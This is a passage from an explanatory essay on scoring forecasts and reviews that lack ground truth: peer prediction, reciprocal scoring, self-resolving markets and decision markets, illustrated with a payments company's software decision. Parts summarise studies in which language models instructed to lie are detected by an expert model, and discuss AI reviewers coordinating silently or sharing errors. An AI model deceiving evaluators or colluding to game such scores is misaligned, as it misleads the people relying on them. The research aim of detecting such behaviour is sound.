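| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no fact, which Qiu and colleagues give as the reason for the low correlations, explains little of the problem. If the scores were normally distributed and perfectly separated the right half of the answers from the wrong half, the correlation would still be 0.80, and such a comparison cannot turn a positive relationship negative.

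Averaging over whole subjects raises the overall correlation to 0.50. The correlation is 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues advise testing several experts on questions with known answers and using the best expert. A buyer would need to test them on questions like its own, because an expert that works well for physics may be useless for business strategy.

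With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers sometimes still scored higher when three of the four participants were deceptive, depending on how the researchers made the comparison.

All of this is encouraging evidence about catching deliberate falsehoods in test answers, but it is very little evidence about the payments report, where an honest agent could be wrong about next year's outages. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may behave differently.

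### Coordinating on something easier than quality

Subtracting blind agreement deals with reviewers who always say "good", but reviewers can coordinate in other ways. Suppose half of the proposals are longer than 30 pages, and length has nothing to do with quality. Both reviewers say "good" to the long ones and "bad" to the rest. Their answers always match on the same proposal and match half the time on different proposals, so they earn $1-0.5=0.5$, whereas they would earn 0.155 by reading carefully and answering honestly.

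In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) study scoring methods that have no access to the truth and don't require knowing how reviewers' opinions are distributed. They prove that under any such method, reviewers will in some situations earn more by coordinating on an easy-to-observe signal, such as page count, than by reading carefully. The organiser sees only the answers and can't tell whether they reflect a paper's quality or its length.

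Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. Shnayder and colleagues note that one study with little collusion had many possible answers, which makes coordination harder.

Language models might coordinate without communicating, because models trained on similar text may react to the same tone or format. Miller and colleagues discuss a related problem, which arises when a reviewer knows something about what the other reviewers will think. An economist on a grant panel who can guess what the computer scientists will say may score higher by reporting that guess than an honest opinion. AI models may be unusually good at such guesses.

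One response is to remove superficial signals before scoring. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) estimates how much information an answer gives about other answers after filtering out style and sentence structure. This should help with tone and formatting, but it can't filter out a shared preference for fashionable designs, because that preference affects the content.

In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked a model about the information that answers share, rather than how good each answer is. They measured this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed probability of each pair of answers and the probability expected if the answers were unrelated. For the two honest reviewers, the distance is also 0.155. When they attacked the evaluation, the measure still ranked a good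 answer above a bad one 70–77% of the time, while other methods could fall towards 50%, the rate for guessing.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) also builds on the data processing inequality. If a score compares an answer with another model's answer, the inequality's guarantee concerns that other answer and not the facts, which may be less protection than buyers hope for.

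### When models make the same mistakes

Even sincere reviewers who read every page can mislead the buyer if they share a mistaken belief. Two reviewers who both overrate fashionable designs can earn 0.155, the same as two who detect real quality. At the NeurIPS conference, the two committees agreed most on paper quality, the score that was the worst predictor of later citations.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. One pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, though the two have no publicly stated link. More accurate models were more likely to agree on the same wrong answer, so a buyer who picks the best available models as reviewers may get less independent opinions.

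*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often went to a wrong one.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models answered six of them incorrectly, and the wrong answers GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models tended to be confident. The sample is small and at least one comparison was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence about how common shared errors are.

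These percentages are easy to misread because they often count only questions that both models get wrong. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions out of 100. Only two of those questions are the same, and both models give the same wrong answer to each. They agree on 100% of their joint errors, although most of their errors are separate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. In this example, that is 2 out of 18, or 11%.

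Qiu and colleagues argue that peer prediction rewards more than similarity, because a participant who understands a difficult problem may also help the expert predict where others will go wrong. They tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from different model families, and smaller experts still did well at telling the honest ones from the deceptive ones. But the deceptive models were instructed to lie. A harder test would use honest models that have all learned the same false lesson about software design.

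### Checking some answers against the truth

The most practical way to address these problems is to check some answers directly. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that even a tiny chance of including a trustworthy reviewer on each task makes honest effort essentially the only equilibrium. However, their model assumes that a reviewer who makes no effort can only guess, which rules out reviewers coordinating on a superficial feature such as page count.

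Gao and colleagues allow for such coordination and recommend a simpler scheme, in which the buyer has a trusted person assess a random sample of the work, rewards reviewers for matching those assessments, and pays a flat fee for the rest. Because a reviewer's pay no longer depends on other reviewers, honest effort can be the best choice whatever the others do.

As an illustration, suppose one point on the multi-task score is worth €5,000 and reading a proposal carefully costs a reviewer €100 of effort. Suppose also that a trusted engineer agrees with honest reviewers as often as they agree with each other. Careful reading then earns an extra €775 on each checked proposal, so checking 13% of proposals is enough to make it worthwhile.

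Using peer prediction for the unchecked proposals makes matters worse. Reviewers who coordinate on page count earn €2,500 for each unchecked proposal and nothing for each checked one. Honest reviewers earn €775 for every proposal, or €675 after subtracting €100 for the effort. Honesty pays better only if the company checks at least 73% of proposals. Gao and colleagues prove that adding peer prediction to the checks never reduces the number of checks needed, for any method of this kind they knew of.

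A trusted engineer who rereads a new proposal can check whether the reviewers read it properly, but can't predict next year's outages any better than they can. The consultancy's hundred finished projects offer a more useful check when results are delayed. The company could mix some of their original proposals with new ones, hide the results, and score reviewers on the old proposals against what happened. Those proposals should be unpublished, because an AI reviewer trained on one might recall how the project ended.

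## Forecasters who are scored on predicting other forecasters

Scoring reviewers on finished projects would also show the payments company whose forecasts tend to come true. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) start with people who have such a record and ask them questions that nobody may ever be able to score, such as how many lives a policy would save. The organiser divides the forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median (middle) forecast and earns more for coming closer. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so a miss of €2 million is penalised four times as heavily as a miss of €1 million.

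The idea is that accurate forecasters will probably give an accurate answer, so the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one yourself. The organiser can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about the year 2100 or a decision that nobody took.

### Why forecasters might do the work

Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. All three writing 0 is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million. The organiser doesn't know the right answer, so they can't tell which equilibrium the forecasters have settled on.

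Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know someone does but don't know who. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching Anna, so all three write 500 million.

This argument does not carry over to the payment that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice. If a group of twelve has one forecaster like Anna and the other eleven write 0, the median is still 0, and people in the opposite group do best by writing 0 too. Under the median rule, forecasters must expect more than half of the other group to work seriously. Karger and colleagues suggest extra safeguards, such as choosing people who value their reputation among teammates and having outside judges rate their reasoning.

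They also give a more general model. A forecaster spends effort $e$, at a cost $C(e)$, to get a private estimate $\theta_i$ of the true value $\theta$, then reports $f$. The forecaster's payoff is

$$-\alpha(f-\theta)^2-\pi(f-\bar f)^2-C(e),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of everyone's forecasts, $\alpha$ is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and $\pi$ is the strength of the prize. The best report is

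$$f=\frac{\alpha\,E[\theta\mid\theta_i]+\pi\,E[\bar f\mid\theta_i]}{\alpha+\pi},$$

a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what they expect others to say. Someone who believes a split will cost €6 million, expects others to say €6.6 million and cares twice as much about the prize as about the truth would report €6.4 million.

In the model, each forecaster's only information is an unbiased private estimate, so that estimate is their best guess about both the truth and the average forecast. Honest reporting is then the best strategy, and a larger prize leads forecasters to put in more effort.

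### A test on questions with known answers

For their first study, Karger and colleagues chose questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021 they asked people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, Covid cases in India and the temperature in Central Park. After they excluded some people for reasons such as failing attention checks, 1,284 remained.

People were randomly assigned to groups that could win $100 in different ways. One group competed to predict the actual outcomes most accurately. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The table shows median error scores in standard deviations of the control group's scores. Lower scores are better.

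| What people were scored on | Main measure | Secondary measure |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to superforecasters (reciprocal) | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Actual outcomes (Brier) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Nothing (control) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, which uses each person's central estimate, the reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the secondary measure, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03).

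However, the secondary measure is a questionable test. Forecasters gave five figures for each quantity, ranging from their 5th percentile to their 95th. The measure adds up the squared distances of all five from the outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same best guess five times, however uncertain they are. This means it is not a proper scoring rule. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight questions and equally wide on the other two, so some of its lead may come from the measure rewarding overconfidence.

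The near-tie on the main measure doesn't prove that the methods are equally good either. When means are compared instead of medians, the reciprocal group did 0.06 worse than the Brier group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 better to 0.19 worse. Brier scoring improved on the control group by only 0.18, so reciprocal scoring could have lost most of that benefit without the study detecting it.

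A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters were competing to predict the actual outcomes accurately. The reference group can't have that incentive when a question has no answer. The study shows that people work harder when they have to match experts who are trying to be right, but not that two groups will stay close to the truth when they have only each other to match.

### A test on pandemic policies

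The second study did have two groups predict each other. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records spent two weeks estimating American Covid deaths. They forecast deaths first without a sudden change of policy, then with one of eleven policies or two bundles taking effect immediately. Karger and colleagues subtracted the second forecast from the first to estimate how many lives each policy would save. They specified immediate adoption because governments often act when deaths are already high, so a forecast that only assumes a policy will pass can mislead.

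The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because both the payment and the teams' shared reading encouraged it. The most effective option in the combined forecasts was a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, with an expected 48,000 lives saved in 2020. The separate estimates for its three parts added up to 64,750, so the forecasters had allowed for overlap.

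Some later research supported the forecasters' ranking. A study of 114 European areas by Sharma and colleagues, which Karger and colleagues cite, found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked such a limit second to last. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most American ones. That is reasonable, but differences in definition also make the apparent matches less convincing. Karger and colleagues also did not register their analysis in advance, so they could choose their comparisons after seeing the forecasts.

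The forecasts of total deaths were easier to check, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, but the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had already reported almost 317,000 by 29 September. The forecasters could still have ranked the policies correctly, but their record and incentives did not prevent a large error over less than 17 months.

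Neither study can show accuracy over decades. The first covered less than a month, and the true effects of the policies in the second will never be observable. Older long-range forecasts don't supply that evidence either, because most have no simple baseline for comparison and the forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

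### Predicting opinion instead of the truth

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest, rather than their own favourites. Reciprocal scoring has the same weakness, because a forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic scores higher by matching that optimism than by giving their own view.

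Karger and colleagues reply that people with good records are usually well calibrated, so betting on their bias is a poor strategy. In an anonymous survey after the pandemic study, though, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes not reported their true beliefs, and four of them gave expected bias in the other team as a reason. The seven put the average difference between belief and report at 15%, which Karger and colleagues call minimal. But 15% of the forecast for 2020 is about 42,000 deaths, nearly as many as the best bundle was supposed to prevent. If people distorted both forecasts in the same direction, much of this error would cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

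This scoring also discourages forecasters from using private information. Suppose a forecaster finds an important article in a language that few people read. If the other group is unlikely to find it, using it will probably lower the forecaster's score. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$, compared with 53% for a team of six. Even in a large team, whoever finds the article must persuade enough teammates to move the median.

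The model above avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters share no information. Suppose instead that everyone has read that a split like the payments company's costs €7 million, and that each engineer's own analysis deserves as much weight as the published figure. An engineer whose analysis suggests €5 million should then believe €6 million. If engineers care equally about the prize and the truth, this engineer reports €6.33 million in the modified model. If they care only about the prize, they all report €7 million, and the company pays for forecasts that add nothing to the figure it already had.

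### The tournament on existential risk

The largest use of reciprocal scoring described here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, questions about years after 2030 used a modified method in which forecasters gave their own estimate and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. This method can reward the prediction without giving forecasters a reason to distort their own estimate.

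The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Reciprocal scoring applied only to later dates, so these results don't test it directly, but they do show how accurate its participants were over about three years.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

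Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

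These results make it hard to know how to use the reciprocal scores. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within both groups people with higher scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among experts, the estimate was 3% for the whole group and 0.24% for the top fifth, which was only five people.

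A buyer who trusted the best scorers most would therefore reduce the estimate by a factor of about four or twelve. But Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters earned their lead by predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know one another's views. On the four AI results, superforecasters were further from the truth than the experts.

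*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. The paper attributes this and other patterns to people looking for evidence that confirmed their views. That may be right, but someone with an unusual view who overestimates how many people share it will get a low reciprocal score even if the view is correct. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it doesn't settle who is right about the long term either.

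### Markets that settle without an outcome

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a prediction market that pays forecasters according to the last forecast, instead of according to the eventual outcome as ordinary markets do. The design is meant to reward private information by letting later forecasters see it.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 1 in 16. The last forecaster becomes the reference, because that person has seen the most information. The final few, $k$ in number, receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns

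$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'},$$

where $q$ is the person's forecast, $q'$ is the one just before it and $r$ is the last one. This is the reduction in cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities fits another.

Suppose the question is whether splitting the program will cost less than keeping it, and the current forecast is 50%. An engineer raises it to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, the engineer earns 0.17 points, and if it is 40%, the engineer loses 0.17. An engineer who repeats 50% earns nothing. If everyone gives the same forecast without thinking, they all earn zero, unlike the lazy forecasters who all wrote 0 and shared the prize.

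Because the ending is random, nobody knows in advance whether they will be last. The flat fee stops forecasters close to the end from exaggerating to sway the last person and then profiting from the agreement. If enough people with fresh information come between a forecaster and the last person, they remove the effect of any exaggeration.

The number of people the market needs depends on what they know. If each person has one clue, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula requires $k$ to be at least six. It can require dozens when clues come in finer gradations, because the effects of small exaggerations are harder to remove. When $k$ is large enough, honesty is an equilibrium if forecasters are rational, share the same prior beliefs and have clues that are independent once the truth is fixed. The theory leaves out the effort of finding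 information, so it doesn't show that people will look for it.

Srinivasan and colleagues leave testing to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes two experiments with self-resolving markets. In one, the self-resolving market estimated the share of black balls as accurately as an ordinary market, possibly because participants didn't understand the difference between the two. In the other, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones.

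### A panel for the payments company

The payments company could run a reciprocal panel in about a week. It would recruit twelve outside engineers who have worked on similar programs, preferably those who best predicted the consultancy's finished projects, and divide them into two groups of six. Everyone would get the agent's report, the incident log and access to the code.

Each engineer would estimate the total two-year cost twice, once assuming the company started the split now and once assuming it kept one program and repaired its worst parts. As in the tournament, they would also predict the other group's median, and only that prediction would affect their pay. Groups of six easily miss things, so anyone who finds an important fact could post it on a page that both groups can read, but the forecasts would stay hidden.

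The medians of the engineers' own estimates might look like this (illustrative figures):

| Total cost over two years | Agent | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the program | €6.2 million | €6.6 million | €6.8 million |
| Keep and repair it | €7.1 million | €6.9 million | €7.0 million |
| Saving from the split | €0.9 million | €0.3 million | €0.2 million |

Both groups favour the split, but they expect much smaller savings than the agent does. The head of engineering should ask what explains the difference before committing most of a year's work. Comparing the engineers' own estimates with their predictions of the other group's estimates would also help. If most expect the split to cost €7.3 million but predict that others will say €6.7 million, they may think their colleagues are following a fashion.

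The company should add some questions it will be able to score, such as the first year's hosting bill if it goes ahead. The answers will come too late to help with this decision, but they will show which engineers to invite next time.

### If the panel consists of AI models

A panel of AI models would cost much less, and the company could keep the groups completely separate. The company could also set how much computing each model uses and check which files it opened, so it would rely less on a prize to get serious work. A cash prize would not affect a model's work unless the model's instructions or training make the score matter.

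Independence is harder to get. If both groups contain copies of the same model, each copy can predict the other group by giving its own usual answer. The scores will be excellent even if that answer is wrong. Different models also share many errors, as earlier comparisons found. If the errors of any two models correlate at 0.5 and each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average forecast of $n$ models has error variance

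$$\sigma^2\left(0.5+\frac{0.5}{n}\right).$$

Even a thousand such models are no more accurate than two forecasters with independent errors. Self-resolving markets have the same problem. Models could easily supply the long sequence of forecasters these markets need, but a mistake the models share would not cancel out.

The company should therefore choose models from several developers and leave out the model that wrote the report. It could also put people in one group and models in the other. If the models predict the people's estimates well but consistently give different estimates themselves, the company would have a specific disagreement to investigate.

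Models need track records too, on questions whose answers they can't have seen in training. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses prediction-market questions that are still open when the models answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses questions that resolve after the model's training data ends. A company that wants a record quickly will have to use questions that resolve within weeks or months, but a model that forecasts those well may still be poor at forecasting what a software design will cost over two years.

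## Forecasting what each option would lead to

Each engineer on the payments company's panel gave two cost estimates, one for splitting the program and one for keeping it. These are conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of what will happen if the company chooses a given option. Plain forecasts can prove wrong because they influence the choice. Suppose the company will split the program only if it expects many outages. A forecast of 20 hours of outages leads it to split the program and have 8, while a forecast of 8 leads it to keep the program and have 20. The conditional forecast "20 hours if we keep it, 8 if we split it" can be right about both options. But as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, a conditional forecast can be checked against an outcome only if someone might take that option.

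A decision market collects conditional forecasts through betting. The organiser sells a "split" contract and a "keep" contract, each of which pays out according to the company's later profit. If the company keeps the program, everyone who bought "split" gets their money back. A trader who pays $x$ for a "split" contract therefore expects to gain

$$P(\text{split})\,\big(E[\text{profit}\mid\text{split}]-x\big),$$

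so it is worth buying until the price reaches the expected profit given a split. The company can then compare the two prices and choose the option with the higher one. The economist Robin Hanson proposed such markets in 1999 and later used the name futarchy for governing by them. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, applies them to moving troops, dismissing a chief executive and raising interest rates.

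### When the harmful option looks better

Suppose the payments company's profit over two years, in units of €100,000, will be 100 if the market for its services is strong and 60 if it is weak, and that the two are equally likely. Splitting the program would lower profit by 5 in either case, so the company should keep the program whole. But managers feel more ambitious in good times. They will learn whether the market for the company's services is strong or weak after the betting closes, then split the program with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak.

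Well-informed traders will work out that

$$E[\text{profit}\mid\text{split}]=0.8\times95+0.2\times55=87,$$

$$E[\text{profit}\mid\text{keep}]=0.2\times100+0.8\times60=68.$$

Both forecasts are correct, but the split appears to raise profit by 19 when it actually lowers it by 5. The difference of 24 comes from market conditions, because a split is more likely when the market is strong. If $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are profit with and without the split, the difference between the prices is $E[Y(1)\mid\text{split}]-E[Y(0)\mid\text{keep}]$, but the company needs $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$.

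A much weaker tendency to split in strong markets would also mislead. If the company split with probability 0.57 in strong markets and 0.43 in weak ones, splitting would still appear to raise profit slightly, because the market affects profit by 40 and the split by only 5.

The bias depends on who knows what when the betting closes:

| Situation | Price of "split" | Price of "keep" | Apparent effect |
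|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company learns the state of the market before deciding | 87 | 68 | +19 |
| Everyone knows the market is strong | 95 | 100 | −5 |
| Everyone knows the market is weak | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| Nobody learns the state of the market before the decision | 75 | 80 | −5 |

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes a similar case in which an election has no effect on the risk of a nuclear attack. Electing either candidate would leave the risk at 2 in 7, but the probability of an attack is 1 in 3 conditional on one candidate winning and 1 in 4 conditional on the other winning, because events abroad are linked to both the election and the attack.

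### The dispute between Dynomight and Hanson

In 2022, the blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional prices have the same weakness as observational studies. People who take vitamins may live longer because they are richer, and companies that split their programs may earn more because their markets are strong. Dynomight later argued that letting the prices determine the decision does not solve the problem, and proposed a test with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A day before betting closes, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. After betting closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

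Coin A is the better bet at the outset, but someone who buys coin B at 90 cents is very unlikely to lose money. If it always lands heads, they gain 10 cents. If it always lands tails, its price falls sharply after the announcement and they get their 90 cents back. When a user of the betting site Manifold ran this market, coin B's price quickly rose to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

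Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can fix this. Suppose a market refunds all bets if the closing price falls below a threshold. Two traders agree on how often that will happen and on everything that follows when it doesn't, and disagree only about how the coin would have landed in the refunded cases. Any formula gives them the same expected payout for the same bid, so they will bid the same amount even though they assign different probabilities to heads.

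The proof is sound, but it shows only that bids cannot reveal what traders believe about cases that never count, not that the worse option will win. It also assumes that a low price always leads to a refund, so it does not apply if the organiser sometimes carries out the low-priced option anyway.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the coin prices were badly biased, but thinks this bias arises only when new information appears after traders set the price and someone then uses that information to decide. An organisation can avoid this by announcing when it will decide, letting insiders trade, and using only the prices from just before the decision. On Manifold, the prices were accurate by the time betting closed, because everyone had learned what coin B was.

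Dynomight's answer is a version with a random ending. Each day, the organiser has a 1 in 30 chance of closing the market at once and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing coin B. Half the time, the market closes before anyone learns what coin B is. If traders expect the organiser to flip coin B in that case, a contract on it is worth

$$\frac{0.59}{1-0.5\times0.41}\approx0.74,$$

because half of the 41% of cases in which coin B always lands tails end in a refund. The price is therefore too high right up to the decision. The mistake costs little here, since 59% is almost as good as 60%. But if coin B had only a 45% chance of being the good kind, it would still trade at 62 cents and beat coin A. Hanson's solution is to treat each day as a separate decision between coin A, coin B and waiting, with a new market just before each one.

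Dynomight and Hanson agree about the arithmetic, and both accept that random choice removes the bias. They disagree about whether a real organisation can ensure that prices reflect all the information it uses to decide. Dynomight assumes that by the time of the decision, the decision-maker or other traders will often know something that a given trader didn't know when betting, so a winning price partly reflects what others have found out. Hanson assumes that the organisation can get that knowledge into the prices first. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example where the bias would keep a chief executive who should be replaced, but describes the case as deliberately bad and the problem as rare.

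Dynomight's assumption is more realistic for the payments company. The head of engineering may hear in confidence that the largest customer is leaving, and will decide over several weeks of meetings. The company could publish what it hears or let its managers bet, but few companies would agree to either. A group of token holders who commit in advance to following a price at noon on Friday comes much closer to meeting Hanson's conditions.

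### Choosing at random some of the time

Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die after the betting. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the company decides as it likes, with the prices as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Traders can win or lose only when the coin decides, and the state of the market doesn't affect the coin, so the prices settle at 75 and 80.

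If the company would otherwise keep the program, this gives it a 1 in 40 chance of a split it doesn't want. The expected cost is €12,500, but the company would actually lose either nothing or €500,000 and most of a year's work. It would also have to carry out the split if the coin came up that way, since traders who expect managers to ignore the coin will go back to betting on the managers' motives.

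Choosing at random less often costs the company less but gives traders less reason to do research. *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw* proposes letting the bets stand only 0.1% of the time and making the rewards 1,000 times larger. A $10,000 subsidy for traders would become $10 million, which the organiser would get back in 99.9% of cases. The post suggests that an insurer could take on the risk for slightly more than $10,000. Commenters reply that someone must still tie up large sums while the market is open, and that distorting a price is cheap when the bets almost never count. The post argues that larger rewards also attract people to correct the distortion.

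Hanson prefers to cancel at random about 5% of the changes that an organisation would otherwise have adopted, because dropping a change usually does less harm than making an unwanted one. The estimated effect depends on how the bets treat those cancellations. If the "keep" contract pays out whenever the company keeps its program, for any reason, its price rises only from 68 to 69, and the split still appears to gain 18. If it pays out only after a random cancellation, both contracts cover the same mix of markets. The cancelled splits would have happened in strong markets 80% of the time, so "keep" is worth $0.8\times100+0.2\times60=92$. "Split" is worth 87, so the true effect of splitting is −5.

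### Decision scoring rules

Forecasters can also have a reason to lie, even if no hidden information affects the choice. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance and wind two-fifths. The last expert to forecast agrees with the figure for wind but believes solar's true chance is one-third. Experts are paid for improving the forecast for the option the company chooses. If this expert reports honestly, the company will choose wind and the expert will earn nothing, so the expert does better by overstating solar's chance enough to keep it ahead of wind.

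If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to improve the solar forecast's Brier score from 0.33 to 0.22 and is paid for that improvement, even though the false claim led the company to the worse investment. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that always choosing the top option can reward false reports whichever scoring rule the organiser uses.

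A decision scoring rule removes this temptation by taking account of how likely the company was to choose each option. If $d_a$ is the probability of choosing option $a$ and $s$ is an ordinary proper score, the forecaster receives

$$\frac{1}{d_a}\,s(\text{forecast for } a,\ \text{outcome}).$$

If the company takes an option that had a 5% chance of being chosen, the score for that option's forecast is multiplied by 20. In expectation, the probability $d_a$ cancels out, so forecasters gain nothing by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues compare this to marking one exam question per student. If any question might be marked, and unlikely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

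Every option, even one that looks bad, must have some chance of being chosen, because nobody has a reason to forecast accurately for an option that the company will never take. But *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as any option's chance approaches zero. If an ordinary score could cost the company €1,000, the same score on an option with a 1% chance could cost €100,000. The incentive to forecast accurately is also guaranteed only for forecasters who consider just the score of their current forecast. Someone planning to bet again may mislead others first and profit by correcting them later.

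Chen and colleagues assume that the choice depends only on the forecasts and chance, but the payments company's choice also depended on the market. If the company divided each score by the overall probability of a split, 0.5, every score would double and the best forecasts would still be 87 and 68. It would have to divide by the probability of a split in the market it saw, which was 0.8 in a strong market and 0.2 in a weak one. A split in a weak market would then count four times as much as one in a strong market, and the best forecasts would be 75 and 80. This works only if managers draw lots at odds they have written down, and hardly any do.

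In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a buyer who always follows the expert's advice and never chooses at random. They prove that such a buyer can reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value, but not honest reports of any further details. For example, rewarding accurate forecasts of outages would encourage the expert to recommend the design whose outages are easiest to predict, even if those outages are terrible. Their solution is to give or sell the expert a share of the project's results. If there are several experts, none of them should be able to profit if the project fails.

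### Asking about the choice itself

The easiest remedy is to reword the question. Forecasters asked "What will profit be if the company splits its program?" may consider what sort of company would do that. The payments company could instead ask, "If the company starts the split on 1 March, whatever it learns about its market before then, what will its profit be over the next 24 months?" A matching question would cover keeping the program. The pandemic forecasters who assumed that each policy took effect immediately used similar wording.

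The question should be about starting the split rather than finishing it, because the companies that finish one are disproportionately those that found it easy. If forecasters are asked to hold "all else equal", they should assume the same market and customers under both options, but not the same number of releases, since more frequent releases are one of the benefits the company hopes for.

This wording suits a panel better than a betting market, because bets have to be settled on what the company actually does. Engineers on a panel who are paid for predicting one another's answers can consider a choice that nobody will force on the company. But nobody will be able to tell from later results whether the engineers answered the question as asked or just estimated how companies that split usually do.

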